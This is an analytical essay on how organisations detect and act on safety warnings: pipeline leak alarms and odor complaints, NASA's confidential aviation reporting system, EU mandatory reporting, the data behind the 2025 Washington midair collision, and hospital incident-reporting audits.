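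The order also gave Sunoco 120 days to investigate when the leak began, using odor complaints as well as readings from its own monitoring systems. Sunoco then had to evaluate its leak-detection system in light of the findings. PHMSA said in its announcement that this should ensure similar leaks are identified immediately, but the order calls for improvements only "where possible", after considering the smallest quantities that the system can detect. Immediately detecting a leak of half a gallon an hour would require something other than a comparison of flows, such as sensors in the soil or regular tests of nearby wells.

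The state separately issued a notice of violation on 18 February 2025, and on 6 March it ordered Energy Transfer to supply bottled water, maintain the treatment systems and submit a long-term cleanup plan. The company also had to give residents a contact for questions and feedback.

### Where the outside reports went

Better instruments would have made little difference at Marshall, where the existing ones triggered alarms within minutes, or during the night at San Pedro Bay. Both control rooms needed staff who would act on the alarms. The NTSB safety alert *Pipeline Safety Management Systems* (2024) argues that a formal system for finding and correcting weaknesses would have prepared them better. Such a system may improve training, but training cannot help a controller recognise a leak that does not register on the screen. At Upper Makefield, residents' complaints were the only sign of the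 leak on the public record for 16 months.

Odor complaints from Marshall could have helped Enbridge, the pipeline's operator, but no dispatcher or firefighter passed them on. A gas company sent out a technician at 8:56 p.m., three hours after the rupture, in response to the first recorded complaint. At 9:25 p.m. a resident told the county's 911 center about a very strong smell of natural gas or perhaps crude oil. Firefighters searched industrial buildings and gas facilities and left before 11 p.m. Seven more people called 911 over the next 14 hours. Dispatchers repeatedly told them that the fire department had already responded, and did not send anyone again until a utility worker had found the oil. The first 911 call came more than six hours before Enbridge first restarted the pipeline, and the NTSB concluded that a call from the firefighters to Enbridge might have prevented both restarts.

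The regional manager's inference from the lack of calls was therefore weak. People had been calling all night, but to 911 and the gas company rather than Enbridge. In a 2009 survey of Enbridge's public awareness program, only 23% of the affected public and 47% of emergency officials considered themselves very well informed about local pipelines. The brochures Enbridge mailed them did not show where its pipeline ran. If half of all ruptures would prompt someone to call the operator by the next morning, the lack of calls would only halve the odds of a rupture, which is weak evidence against a night of leak alarms.

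The NTSB responded by urging fire chiefs and 911 centers to get details of local pipelines from the operators. After San Pedro Bay, it recommended that the Coast Guard develop procedures for telling pipeline operators when a ship may have damaged a pipe. These measures cost little because they mainly require organisations to share information with each other.

### The defence that most alarms are false

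Controllers in both accidents had good reason to doubt any single alarm. Enbridge's analysts handled an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. If only one of these had been a rupture, a controller who dismissed every alarm would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Accident reports leave out the many occasions when an alarm had a harmless cause such as column separation.

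However, that average covers Enbridge's whole network, and column separation was a rare explanation for alarms on Line 6B. Staff had attributed only three earlier leak alarms on the line to it, all since July 2009 and none near Marshall. The NTSB found that the controllers had not checked the alarm history or the elevation of the route before accepting that explanation.

The odds of a rupture also change as evidence accumulates. Suppose they start at 1 to 2,000, and that pressure near zero after ten minutes of pumping and a large gap between the volumes sent and received are each 20 times as common in ruptures as in other alarms. Seeing both signs would raise the odds to 20 × 20 = 400 to 2,000, or about one chance in six. These factors are invented, and multiplying them overstates the case because severe column separation could cause both signs. Repeated alarms from the same software, like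 the eight at San Pedro Bay, add even less because a single fault could trigger all of them.

Even a modest chance of a leak can justify a check if the check takes little effort. Enbridge had staff in Marshall, and one of them confirmed the oil 24 minutes after the call from Consumers Energy. Sending someone before the first restart might have kept 683,436 gallons out of the wetland. At San Pedro Bay, almost two and a half hours of daylight were left when the first alarm sounded. A boat sent promptly would have had a better chance of finding the oil than one sent at 3:30 a.m. with a spotlight.

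The defence is stronger as an argument against rules that require a full shutdown for every alarm. Enbridge had such a rule, and its staff learned to work around it, probably in part because the alarm was so often harmless. Fewer false alarms would make such a rule easier to follow. Beta had already spent money on reducing them in 2020, when it upgraded the link between the platform and the shore, but the interruptions continued.

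Most odor complaints may be false leads, and a smell by itself seldom identifies its source, so the follow-up needs to be capable of detecting the suspected leak. At Marshall, the firefighters used a combustible gas indicator, which according to the NTSB would probably have registered the oil only at very close range. Their negative result was evidence against a gas leak but almost no evidence against an oil leak. When drinking water smells, a laboratory can test a sample for petroleum. The senator's timeline lists no inspection of the Upper Makefield wells before January 2025. At the leak's average rate, about ten more barrels of fuel leaked into the ground during each month of waiting.

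## Aviation: confidential reports to a body outside the regulator

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 hit Mount Weather, Virginia, while descending in cloud towards Dulles International Airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, missed the mountain and reported the error to their company. The accident prompted the United States to create a national channel for such reports. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report mistakes and hazards to the space agency, NASA, which has no power to punish them.

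### The near miss before Flight 514

Both crews misunderstood what it meant to be "cleared" for an approach. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) describes how a controller cleared Flight 514 to approach runway 12 when it was still 44 miles from the airport, without giving a minimum altitude. The captain saw 1,800 feet on his approach chart and thought he could now descend to that altitude, but it applied only after a point called Round Hill, much closer to the airport. He noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a route leading to Round Hill, discussed this with his crew and decided that the clearance allowed him to go lower. The aircraft struck the ground at about 1,670 feet.

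The United crew had also descended to 1,800 feet too early, about 25 miles out, and realised this only when they reviewed the chart after landing. United had started an anonymous reporting programme that January and promised not to punish anyone for what they reported. After receiving the crew's report, United asked several other pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the company saw no need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator. United sent its own crews a notice reminding them to check the other minimum altitudes before starting down. The NTSB did not name the airline, but NASA's *ASRS*, a paper written around 2002, did.

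NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary newsletter, presents the near miss as showing that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. That is true, but according to the NTSB, a United representative did contact the FAA's control tower at Dulles. He believed controllers had agreed to issue this clearance about 30 miles from the airport in future and to monitor flights on radar when they had time, though he may have misunderstood them. Either way, some FAA staff had heard about the problem before a controller cleared Flight 514 at 44 miles.

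TWA itself had raised the issue four years earlier. In July 1970 it wrote to the FAA that pilots and controllers needed to agree on what a pilot could do after receiving a clearance that gave no altitude, and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA replied that it was studying the problem. That December it issued an internal notice telling controllers to guard against misinterpretation, but cancelled the notice in June 1971. FAA witnesses later testified that they had been unaware of any potential misunderstanding. The NTSB listed the agency's failure to resolve the confusion in good time as a contributing factor in the accident.

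A warning to other airlines might still have saved Flight 514. About half an hour before the crash, the pilot of another airliner received a similar clearance, asked the controller for the minimum safe altitude and landed without trouble. The TWA captain had doubts but did not ask. An account of a near miss on the same approach would have given him a strong reason to ask.

### Why NASA receives the reports

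Before the accident, the FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe procedures around airports. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept such information to themselves because they feared punishment. Since 1968, the FAA had promised immunity to people who reported near midair collisions, and in spring 1975 it extended the idea to other hazards. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the circular announcing the programme, invited pilots, controllers and anyone else to report problems to the FAA itself.

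The agency offered to waive disciplinary action in return, except for crimes, accidents, reckless operation, wilful misconduct and gross negligence. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) reports that the FAA's acting head, James Dow, had to win a bureaucratic battle to get strong incentives for reporting. Even so, a pilot who used the programme was confessing to the agency that could suspend his licence, and had only that agency's promise not to. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, was sceptical. It wanted a third party to process the reports and keep them confidential, according to the FAA's chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's blog post *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

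The FAA soon came to the same view and asked NASA to take over. NASA had a group that studied human error in aviation, and it wanted the data for research. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, explains the change as a response to obvious misgivings about a regulator collecting sensitive reports. This is a participant's account, and it doesn't compare the number of reports under the two arrangements. But it fits the union's objection, which came before NASA was involved.

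NASA's independence has limits. The FAA pays for the collection and analysis of reports and has a seat on the system's advisory committee, along with pilots' groups and other parts of the industry. But NASA controls the information that would identify a reporter. The federal regulation that protects the reports also names NASA as their recipient. Linda Connell, a later director of the system, described this to AOPA as a strong assurance that the system would remain a safe place to report.

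### What a reporter gets in return

Anyone may file a report, including passengers, but most reporters work in aviation. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules, which protect reporters in two ways. First, NASA won't give the FAA anything that reveals who was involved, and the FAA may not use the report to take action against anyone. Second, if the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, for example from a controller, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets certain conditions.

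The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years. The pilot must also prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware of it or should have become aware of it. The ten-day limit applies only to the waiver, so NASA can still learn from a later report.

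The table shows how these rules combine when the FAA already knows about a violation from another source.

| The pilot's situation | Can the FAA use the report against the pilot? | Can it fine or suspend the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent error, reported in time | No | No |
| Inadvertent error, reported three weeks after noticing it | No | Yes |
| Inadvertent error, reported in time, with another violation two years before | No | Yes |
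| Deliberate violation, reported in time | No | Yes |
| Accident or crime | Yes | Yes |

NASA forwards reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, without removing the reporter's name. The system is therefore meant for near misses and smaller errors. Controllers do not get the penalty waiver because they have a separate programme.

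Reynard writes that the original, broader waiver caused arguments from the start, and that the FAA narrowed it in July 1979 with the agreement of the industry's advisers. He believed the original version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He thought a reporting system could perhaps start without a waiver of penalties, but could not work if the regulator could use the reports as evidence. The number of reports grew after 1979, which suggests that reporters did not need the broader waiver, but this growth does not show how many would have come forward with no waiver at all.

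### How a report moves through NASA

The top of each form is an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps it with the date and later returns it to the reporter, who can use it to prove to the FAA that the report was on time. NASA keeps no copy, so it then cannot identify the reporter even if someone demands the name. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

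NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with figures up to 2023, describes the other steps. Two analysts, usually retired or active pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They sort it by type and decide whether it describes a hazard that somebody needs to hear about at once. They also group reports from different people about the same event. If a report merits fuller analysis, an analyst may telephone the reporter to ask what happened and why. The analyst has to call before NASA returns the strip, because afterwards NASA no longer knows whom to call. The analyst then codes the report, removes any remaining names and details that could identify people or companies, and adds it to a public database. NASA destroys the original.

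The database contains only a selection of the reports. Analysts choose which to include, and Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes their choice as subjective. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not check whether the reports are accurate. A search for fatigue, for example, will therefore return what some crew members believed had happened, in reports that an analyst considered worth including.

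By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports. It usually received more than 10,000 a month, but in February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the February reports, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, and flight attendants 15%. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each sent about 3%. In *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter of operation.

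### What happens to the warnings

When a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, which might be an FAA office, an airport or a manufacturer. It sends alert bulletins for urgent hazards and "For Your Information" notices for others, and it discusses some of these hazards with the FAA in a monthly call, but it cannot order anyone to act.

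One alert in 2023 concerned a radio beacon called Gipper, where aircraft sometimes fly a loop while they wait for permission to continue. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed the loop in opposite directions, so a pilot could follow the chart correctly and still turn the opposite way from what the controller expected. An FAA official confirmed the discrepancy, told the control centre in Chicago about it and expected corrected charts by 5 October 2023. In another case that year, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" marking a closed area of pavement and move it closer to the runway. The area already met official standards, so an inspection against them would have found nothing wrong.

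NASA also credits reports with influencing broader changes, including a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. The reports' contribution to that rule is harder to establish because several sources of evidence shaped it. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Many alerts have had no visible result. NASA sent 130 alerts in the system's first quarter of operation. Recipients were acting on 70, replied to 38 without taking action, and did not reply to the other 22. Some of these alerts may have been mistaken, or the hazard may have been too small to justify a change. But even TWA's 1970 letter, a correct and specific warning that a large airline sent under its own name, led only to a temporary notice. A confidential channel makes it easier to send such a warning, but does not give the regulator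 a new duty to act on it.

NASA sent one alert for every 11 reports in that first quarter of operation, but only one for every 246 in February 2026. The early reporters may have described hazards that had built up over years, whereas today's reports often concern a crew's own error, which requires no repair. Analysts could also be passing on a smaller share of the real hazards. The ratio alone does not show which explanation is right, but Corrie (1997), in *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, reported that an evaluation by the FAA and NASA had found that the alerts needed improvement. Corrie also considered the limits imposed by confidentiality an important factor in any improvement. For example, an airport manager who receives an alert about a confusing sign cannot call the pilot to ask exactly where it was.

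### Airlines' own programmes

Airlines also collect reports from their own staff. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA agree on terms that give pilots limited protection from discipline when they report mistakes. Representatives of all three review the reports. The airline can then correct its training or procedures quickly, and staff may report local problems they would not think worth sending to a national system.

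In its paper on confidential reporting, NASA warned that airlines' own programmes could have the same weakness as United's in 1974. It said that staff may withhold information because of legal liability, a company may want to suppress information that makes it look worse than its competitors, and other airlines learn nothing unless the company shares its data. NASA has an interest in promoting its own system, but the TWA accident gives some support to the last point. Most airline programmes had agreed to share data with NASA by the time the paper appeared, and the FAA's current rules allow companies to transfer copies of staff reports electronically.

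A second kind of programme, *flight operational quality assurance* (FOQA), doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. An airline routinely downloads data from its aircraft's recorders, including data from flights on which nothing appeared to go wrong. Software compares measurements such as speed, altitude and rate of descent with set limits and flags flights that exceeded them. An FAA enforcement manual, FAA (2007), lists FOQA and ASAP alongside the NASA system as voluntary safety programmes.

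Flight data recorders and crew reports cover different failures. A flight data recorder can show that an aircraft approached too fast on a flight its pilots considered normal. But it has the same detection threshold problem as a pipeline alarm, and it does not record what the pilots believed. On Flight 514, it showed a continuous descent at a nearly constant rate to about the altitude the crew intended. Investigators learned from the cockpit voice recorder why the crew had chosen that altitude. The United flight in October landed normally, and the company learned from the crew's report that they had misread the chart. Modern software that compares an aircraft's position with a terrain map could flag such a flight, but the airline would still need to ask the crew why they had descended.

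NASA's system is designed to answer that question. Reynard wrote in the mid-1990s that more than 70% of the reports described human errors, and that most reporters openly admitted their own. Investigators rarely get such accounts after a fatal accident. The reports therefore contain information that other monitoring would probably miss. However, the 70% figure does not show how many of the events were unknown to everyone else, and a controller or an airline's software may have noticed some of them.

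### How much the reports leave out

The best way to measure the capture rate of crew reports would be to match them with recorder data from the same flights. If the software flagged 200 approaches as too fast and the crews had reported 30 of them, the capture rate for that kind of event would be 15%. Neither NASA's briefing nor the FAA's circular gives such a rate, so the system's own figures don't show what share of events crews report.

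Such a study would have to separate spontaneous reports from prompted ones. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an encyclopaedia article, notes that many flight-data programmes encourage crews to write a report when the software may have flagged their flight. Counting these prompted reports would make the capture rate look too high, just as an operator's capture rate looks too high when its list includes failures it learned about from outsiders. Even a careful study would measure only how often pilots report events that recorders can detect, such as excessive speed, and would reveal little about how often they report a misunderstood clearance.

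The number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens unless the capture rate, the share of events that get reported, is known. Suppose pilots report 40 of 100 runway errors at one airport and 10 of 500 at another. The first airport has four times as many reports but only a fifth as many errors. The number of reports also depends on how many aircraft are flying, so it can fall without flying becoming safer. NASA (2021) attributed a 39% fall in reports, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, to the pandemic's effect on air traffic.

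The penalty waiver also influences who chooses to report. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, so has good reason to file a report within ten days. A mechanic who suspects a mistake that nobody else will notice has less to gain from the waiver. The reports may therefore contain relatively many violations that the FAA was likely to notice anyway, and relatively few deliberate ones, which the waiver excludes. NASA's paper states that the reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one.

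Airlines face the same difficulty. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a joint ASAP for charter companies. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, ACSF counts 2,079 reports on 1,458 events in 2025. It treats a fall in numbers as encouraging but promises to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) covers an earlier drop, which the foundation suggested might reflect seasonal effects, better training or lower participation. AIN considered lower participation more likely because reports to NASA had stayed high, at about 11,000 a month. That suspicion is reasonable, but different people report to the two systems, so NASA's numbers cannot establish why charter reports fell. In its review of the first half of 2026, the foundation concludes that its data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much risk has changed (ACSF,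 2026).

None of this matters much when a single report is enough to establish a hazard. The Gipper charts, for example, contradicted each other however many pilots had noticed. But it matters when a regulator has to decide which of several problems is most common, or notice that a familiar type of near miss has become more frequent. Those tasks require data on every flight and someone to analyse it, as the 2025 midair collision over Washington showed.

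### Mandatory reporting in the European Union

European law requires certain aviation staff to report serious safety events and protects those who do. Under Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and certain other staff must report specified kinds of serious events within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. They normally report to their employer, which then has 72 hours to inform the national aviation authority. Countries and companies must also accept voluntary reports about other events.

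Unlike NASA's system, the regulation requires a company that finds a safety risk in its reports to decide what to do about it and monitor whether the measures work. The company must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and, where the law requires them, final results, normally within three months. The authority can press the company if its response is inadequate, though a warning can still be misjudged.

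Reporters' protection in Europe depends less on who receives the report than it does in the United States. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and authorities may not start proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only because of a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. If the regulator learns of an error by another route, people who reported it to NASA have an advantage, because the FAA's waiver can still spare them a penalty. But the waiver does not provide explicit protection against employers, as the European rules do. An American employer that never learns who wrote a report to NASA cannot punish anyone for it, but may discover the same error in its own data.

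A legal duty to report should produce a more complete record of events that several people have seen, since each of them risks a penalty for keeping quiet. The duty is less effective for errors known only to the people who made them. Reynard also argued that compulsory reports may be superficial because the writers are wary of how others will use them, whereas volunteers want someone to pursue the problem. He offered no measurements, and the European system addresses part of his concern by protecting reporters. The United crew of October 1974 had landed safely and could have said nothing. A duty to report would have applied to them only if their mistake fell into a specified category, and enforcing it would have required someone else to know what they had done.

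## The 2025 Washington midair collision: warnings in data nobody had analysed

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest aviation accident in the United States since November 2001. The FAA held radar records of thousands of earlier encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport, but had not used them to track the risk of a collision. In 2013, its own controllers had asked it to move the helicopter route.

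### A narrow gap over the river

The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A controller had asked the jet, PSA Airlines Flight 5342, to land on runway 33 instead of the main runway, and the approach to runway 33 crosses Route 4. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. In March 2025 the NTSB warned that even a helicopter at the 200-foot limit could pass about 75 feet below an airplane on that approach, or closer if it strayed from the shoreline.

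The helicopter's instructor pilot had twice told the controller he could see the jet, and had asked for *visual separation*, in which a pilot takes responsibility for seeing and avoiding another aircraft. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), concludes that he was probably looking at a different airplane. The crew probably also thought they were below 200 feet. Small errors in the altimeter system, each within its permitted limits, could together make it read about 100 feet too low.

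### What the counts measure

After the accident, the NTSB received counts of earlier encounters from Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The FAA oversees this programme, through which airlines and others pool safety data. ASIAS had done the counting, although FlightGlobal credited the NTSB with finding the closest encounters when the figures became public in March 2025. ASIAS analysts used radar data on commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings.

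| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Encounters | Average per month | Encounters per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile (6,076 feet) | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 390 | 1 in 62 (1.6%) |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 | 1 in 4,500 (0.022%) |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 | 1 in 11,100 (0.009%) |

The two smaller groups are subsets of the first. The NTSB's table gives 0.004% for the 85 closest encounters, but 85 divided by 944,179 is 0.009%. The rate per landing is higher than the rate per operation, because 96% of all the encounters and all 85 of the closest involved an arriving airplane. If half of the operations were landings, there was one encounter for every 32 landings and one of the closest encounters for every 5,600.

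These figures are not counts of near misses. An airplane and a helicopter a mile apart may be in no danger, and the radar data did not show whether a pilot was using visual separation, which allows aircraft to pass much closer than usual.

Pilots and controllers had reported far fewer events. Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024 (the match with the 85 closest encounters is a coincidence). A search of NASA's public database, which holds only a selection of reports, found 33 such reports from 1988 to 2024. In one report, a pilot landing on runway 33 described a helicopter whose crew said they could see the airplane but then appeared to turn into its path.

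### Who held the records

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization employs the controllers and manages the airspace, which makes it the operator here. A separate branch of the FAA regulates airlines and also oversees the Air Traffic Organization. The evidence about helicopters near the airport was spread across several systems:

| Record | Who could use it | Main purpose | What it contained |
|---|---|---|---|
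| Radar flight paths (PDARS) | Air Traffic Organization | Measuring traffic efficiency | 348 encounters within 500 feet involving helicopters on Routes 1 and 4, January 2018 to February 2025 |
| Automated risk scores (ARIA) | Air Traffic Organization, ASIAS | Choosing encounters for staff to review | 874 flagged encounters, June 2022 to May 2025 |
| Airliners' flight recorders | Airlines, ASIAS | Airlines' safety monitoring | 5,328 cockpit traffic warnings caused by helicopters, 2021 to 2024 |
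| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Airlines, ASIAS | Finding and correcting hazards | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Air Traffic Organization, ASIAS | Analysing trends and risks | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | Tracking hazards | None near the airport, October 2019 to February 2025 |

Nobody routinely combined the distances in the first two systems to look for patterns. FAA staff reviewed the flagged encounters largely to see whether anyone had broken a rule. They classified none of the 874 as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers had reported close calls during the same period. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for studying such encounters together, but suspended it for revision after three months. By January 2026 the agency was using the process only in limited areas.

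The Army had even less information. It did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety monitoring, and pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. When FAA analysts later examined 13 months of radar data, they found that 260 of the 523 helicopters on the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Helicopter operators also seldom learned that their aircraft had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit, though one operator changed its procedures after it found out.

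Outsiders would have struggled to compile the same counts. The FAA had a public database of near midair collisions but stopped updating it in 2021 because of a software change. Researchers could obtain the position signals that many aircraft broadcast, but about 79% of helicopter flights on the Washington routes were military, and Army procedures prevented crews from switching on those broadcasts in flight. Even the NTSB had limited access to the pooled ASIAS data. Under a 2012 agreement, it could request the data only in connection with specific airline accidents, and the programme's board had to approve each request, so the NTSB could not have searched the data for likely accident sites in advance.

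### Warnings from the control tower

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area as the later accident. Controllers at the airport then formed a helicopter working group, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the approach to runway 33. A former member told investigators that the group had given the proposal to the tower's manager, but he knew of no formal reply. Another recalled hearing that the route had to stay where it was for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB could not obtain any records of the requests or responses, so this account depends on interviews and testimony.

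In 2022 the group tried a smaller measure, proposing that the helicopter chart mark three "hotspots" to warn pilots where the risk of collision was higher. It chose them by reviewing encounters flagged by ARIA, and one was where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The FAA's charting office rejected the idea because hotspots were a label for hazards on the ground and the chart specification did not include them. It did adopt the proposal's changes to helicopter zone boundaries, which the group had designed in response to noise complaints.

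A former quality control specialist at the tower told investigators that she had repeatedly warned managers about the misuse of visual separation and had suffered retaliation. She also said that managers discouraged reports of aircraft coming too close to each other because the reports made the tower look bad. Other controllers said they felt comfortable reporting concerns, so her experience may not have been typical.

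The people who first noticed the hazard therefore worked for the operator, and they told it where the danger was. Another confidential channel would have added little in this case, because if a controller had reported Route 4 to NASA, NASA would have had to pass the warning to the FAA, which already had it.

### The NTSB's findings and powers

The NTSB listed several probable causes, beginning with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review routes and available data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also cited too much reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's high workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors.

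The board found that the FAA's Air Traffic Organization had been made aware of the collision risk and had had several opportunities to identify it. In a presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) pointed out that the FAA required the companies it regulated to share information about hazards with others who could help, but its guidance for its own Air Traffic Organization did not require this.

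The FAA had designed the airspace, directed the traffic, held most of the data and decided what to do about the controllers' proposals. The office that had overseen its Air Traffic Organization since 2004 was also part of the FAA. The NTSB neither runs nor regulates air traffic. Its chair, Homendy (2026), described it to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* as an independent agency with a duty to establish the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident. It could therefore blame the FAA publicly without having to defend the FAA's earlier decisions.

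However, the NTSB can only recommend changes. It called for the development of collision-avoidance systems in 1969, but the FAA did not require them on large airliners until 1989, after a midair collision near Los Angeles had killed 82 people. The board also depends on others for evidence, and it complained that the FAA had repeatedly failed to provide information during this investigation. Although independent, the board does not monitor everyday flying. The FAA had first published the Washington helicopter chart in 1986 on the NTSB's recommendation, but the board issued its urgent warning about Route 4 only after the accident.

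### Would a routine check have flagged the site?

After an accident, investigators know which airport, route and runway to examine. Busy airspace produces so many encounters that searching almost any part of it might turn up worrying numbers. This objection partly applies to the count of 15,214 close encounters. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and Price noted that the first estimates conflicted with later ones. Without the same count for other airports, we cannot tell from this one whether Washington was unusual. Nor could anyone have used it to predict when a collision would happen, since there were about 13 such encounters a day for 39 months without one.

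The FAA did compare airports before the accident, and an official testified that Washington had not stood out. One available measure supports his testimony. Collision-avoidance systems issued instructions to climb, descend or adjust vertical speed 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th out of 257 airports on this measure.

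But that measure could not detect the danger on the approach to runway 33 because the system, to avoid false alarms, gives no such instructions to a descending airplane below 900 feet. ASIAS had used these alerts to identify some risk near two bridges farther from the airport, but it missed encounters closer in because of the same limit. The FAA's comparison also combined all kinds of traffic, which could obscure a problem specific to helicopters.

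A routine search of radar positions would have done better. The NTSB's map of encounters since 2018 shows several concentrations, including one at the crash site and others on the approaches to runways 1 and 19. The crash site would probably have been on a shortlist, though not necessarily at the top. Only about 7% of airplanes landing towards the north used runway 33, and an Army pilot who had flown Route 4 about 200 times estimated that he had met traffic for that runway fewer than ten times. Ranking places only by number of encounters could put busier ones above one where encounters were rarer but the margin was smaller.

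The controllers' work is better evidence because it came before the accident. Using the FAA's own data, they picked three places, one of which became the crash site. They had some help from hindsight too, since the 2013 near miss had already drawn their attention to that place.

A reviewer could also have found the narrow gap without any encounter data, by calculating it from the route's maximum altitude and the standard angle of descent to the runway, both of which the FAA had published. The gap was 75 feet, less than the altimeter error of about 100 feet. FAA rules required a review of helicopter charts every year, but the agency could not produce records of any for Washington. The same calculation for every charted helicopter route might have flagged many sites, but adding a warning to a chart takes little work, and controllers could hold helicopters back while an airplane landed, as they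 often did at Washington. The hindsight objection is therefore a weak defence of the FAA's decision to leave Route 4 unchanged.

### Changes since the accident

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the collision, and on 14 March 2025 it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. An Army Black Hawk still came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically of an airliner on 1 May 2025, according to Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*. That was close enough to have met the definition used for the count of 15,214, but not the stricter one used for the 85.

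By January 2026 the FAA had also removed the rest of Route 4 and Route 6, adjusted other routes and zones, and created a new helicopter path with a defined width. It had used radar distances and other data to look for conflicts on helicopter routes elsewhere in the country. The FAA told the NTSB that it had analysed Washington separately, but had not given the board that analysis by the time of the final report. In December 2025 the FAA's head announced a single safety management system for the whole agency, which could make it easier to combine data but would not put an outsider in charge of judging the results.

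In letters dated 17 February 2026, NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters occur. It also asked the FAA to tell aircraft operators promptly when their aircraft had a near miss or triggered a collision alert. It requested a reply within 90 days. A public database would let airlines, helicopter operators and outside researchers compare airports without waiting for an accident. It would need to include military helicopters, which made up most of the traffic on the Washington routes.

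## Hospitals: what internal incident reports miss

Hospitals record most of the care they give, whether or not anything goes wrong. An outside reviewer can therefore check the records from a random sample of hospital stays for signs of harm, then ask each hospital whether its staff had reported the harm. This directly measures the capture rate, which is not possible with the pipeline forms or the reports to NASA.

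The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice studied how much of the harm to Medicare patients hospitals capture. Medicare is the federal insurance programme that mainly serves people aged 65 and over. In the first study, hospitals' reporting systems had captured about 14% of the harm. In the second, which also counted other kinds of monitoring, hospitals had captured 35% and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the rest.

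### The 2012 audit

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) traced cases of harm that an earlier review of records had found. That review covered a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. The first screening was for three signs: a billed diagnosis that the patient did not have on arrival, evidence of possible harm in the notes, or a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the records of the 420 cases that showed at least one sign. Dorrill (2022), presenting the office's method, adds that a panel of physicians met to reach a consensus.

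The physicians identified 302 harm events. They classed 128 as adverse events, which included harm that prolonged a hospital stay, permanently disabled the patient or caused death. The other 174 needed treatment but did no lasting damage. Not all of this harm involved a mistake, and some was unavoidable.

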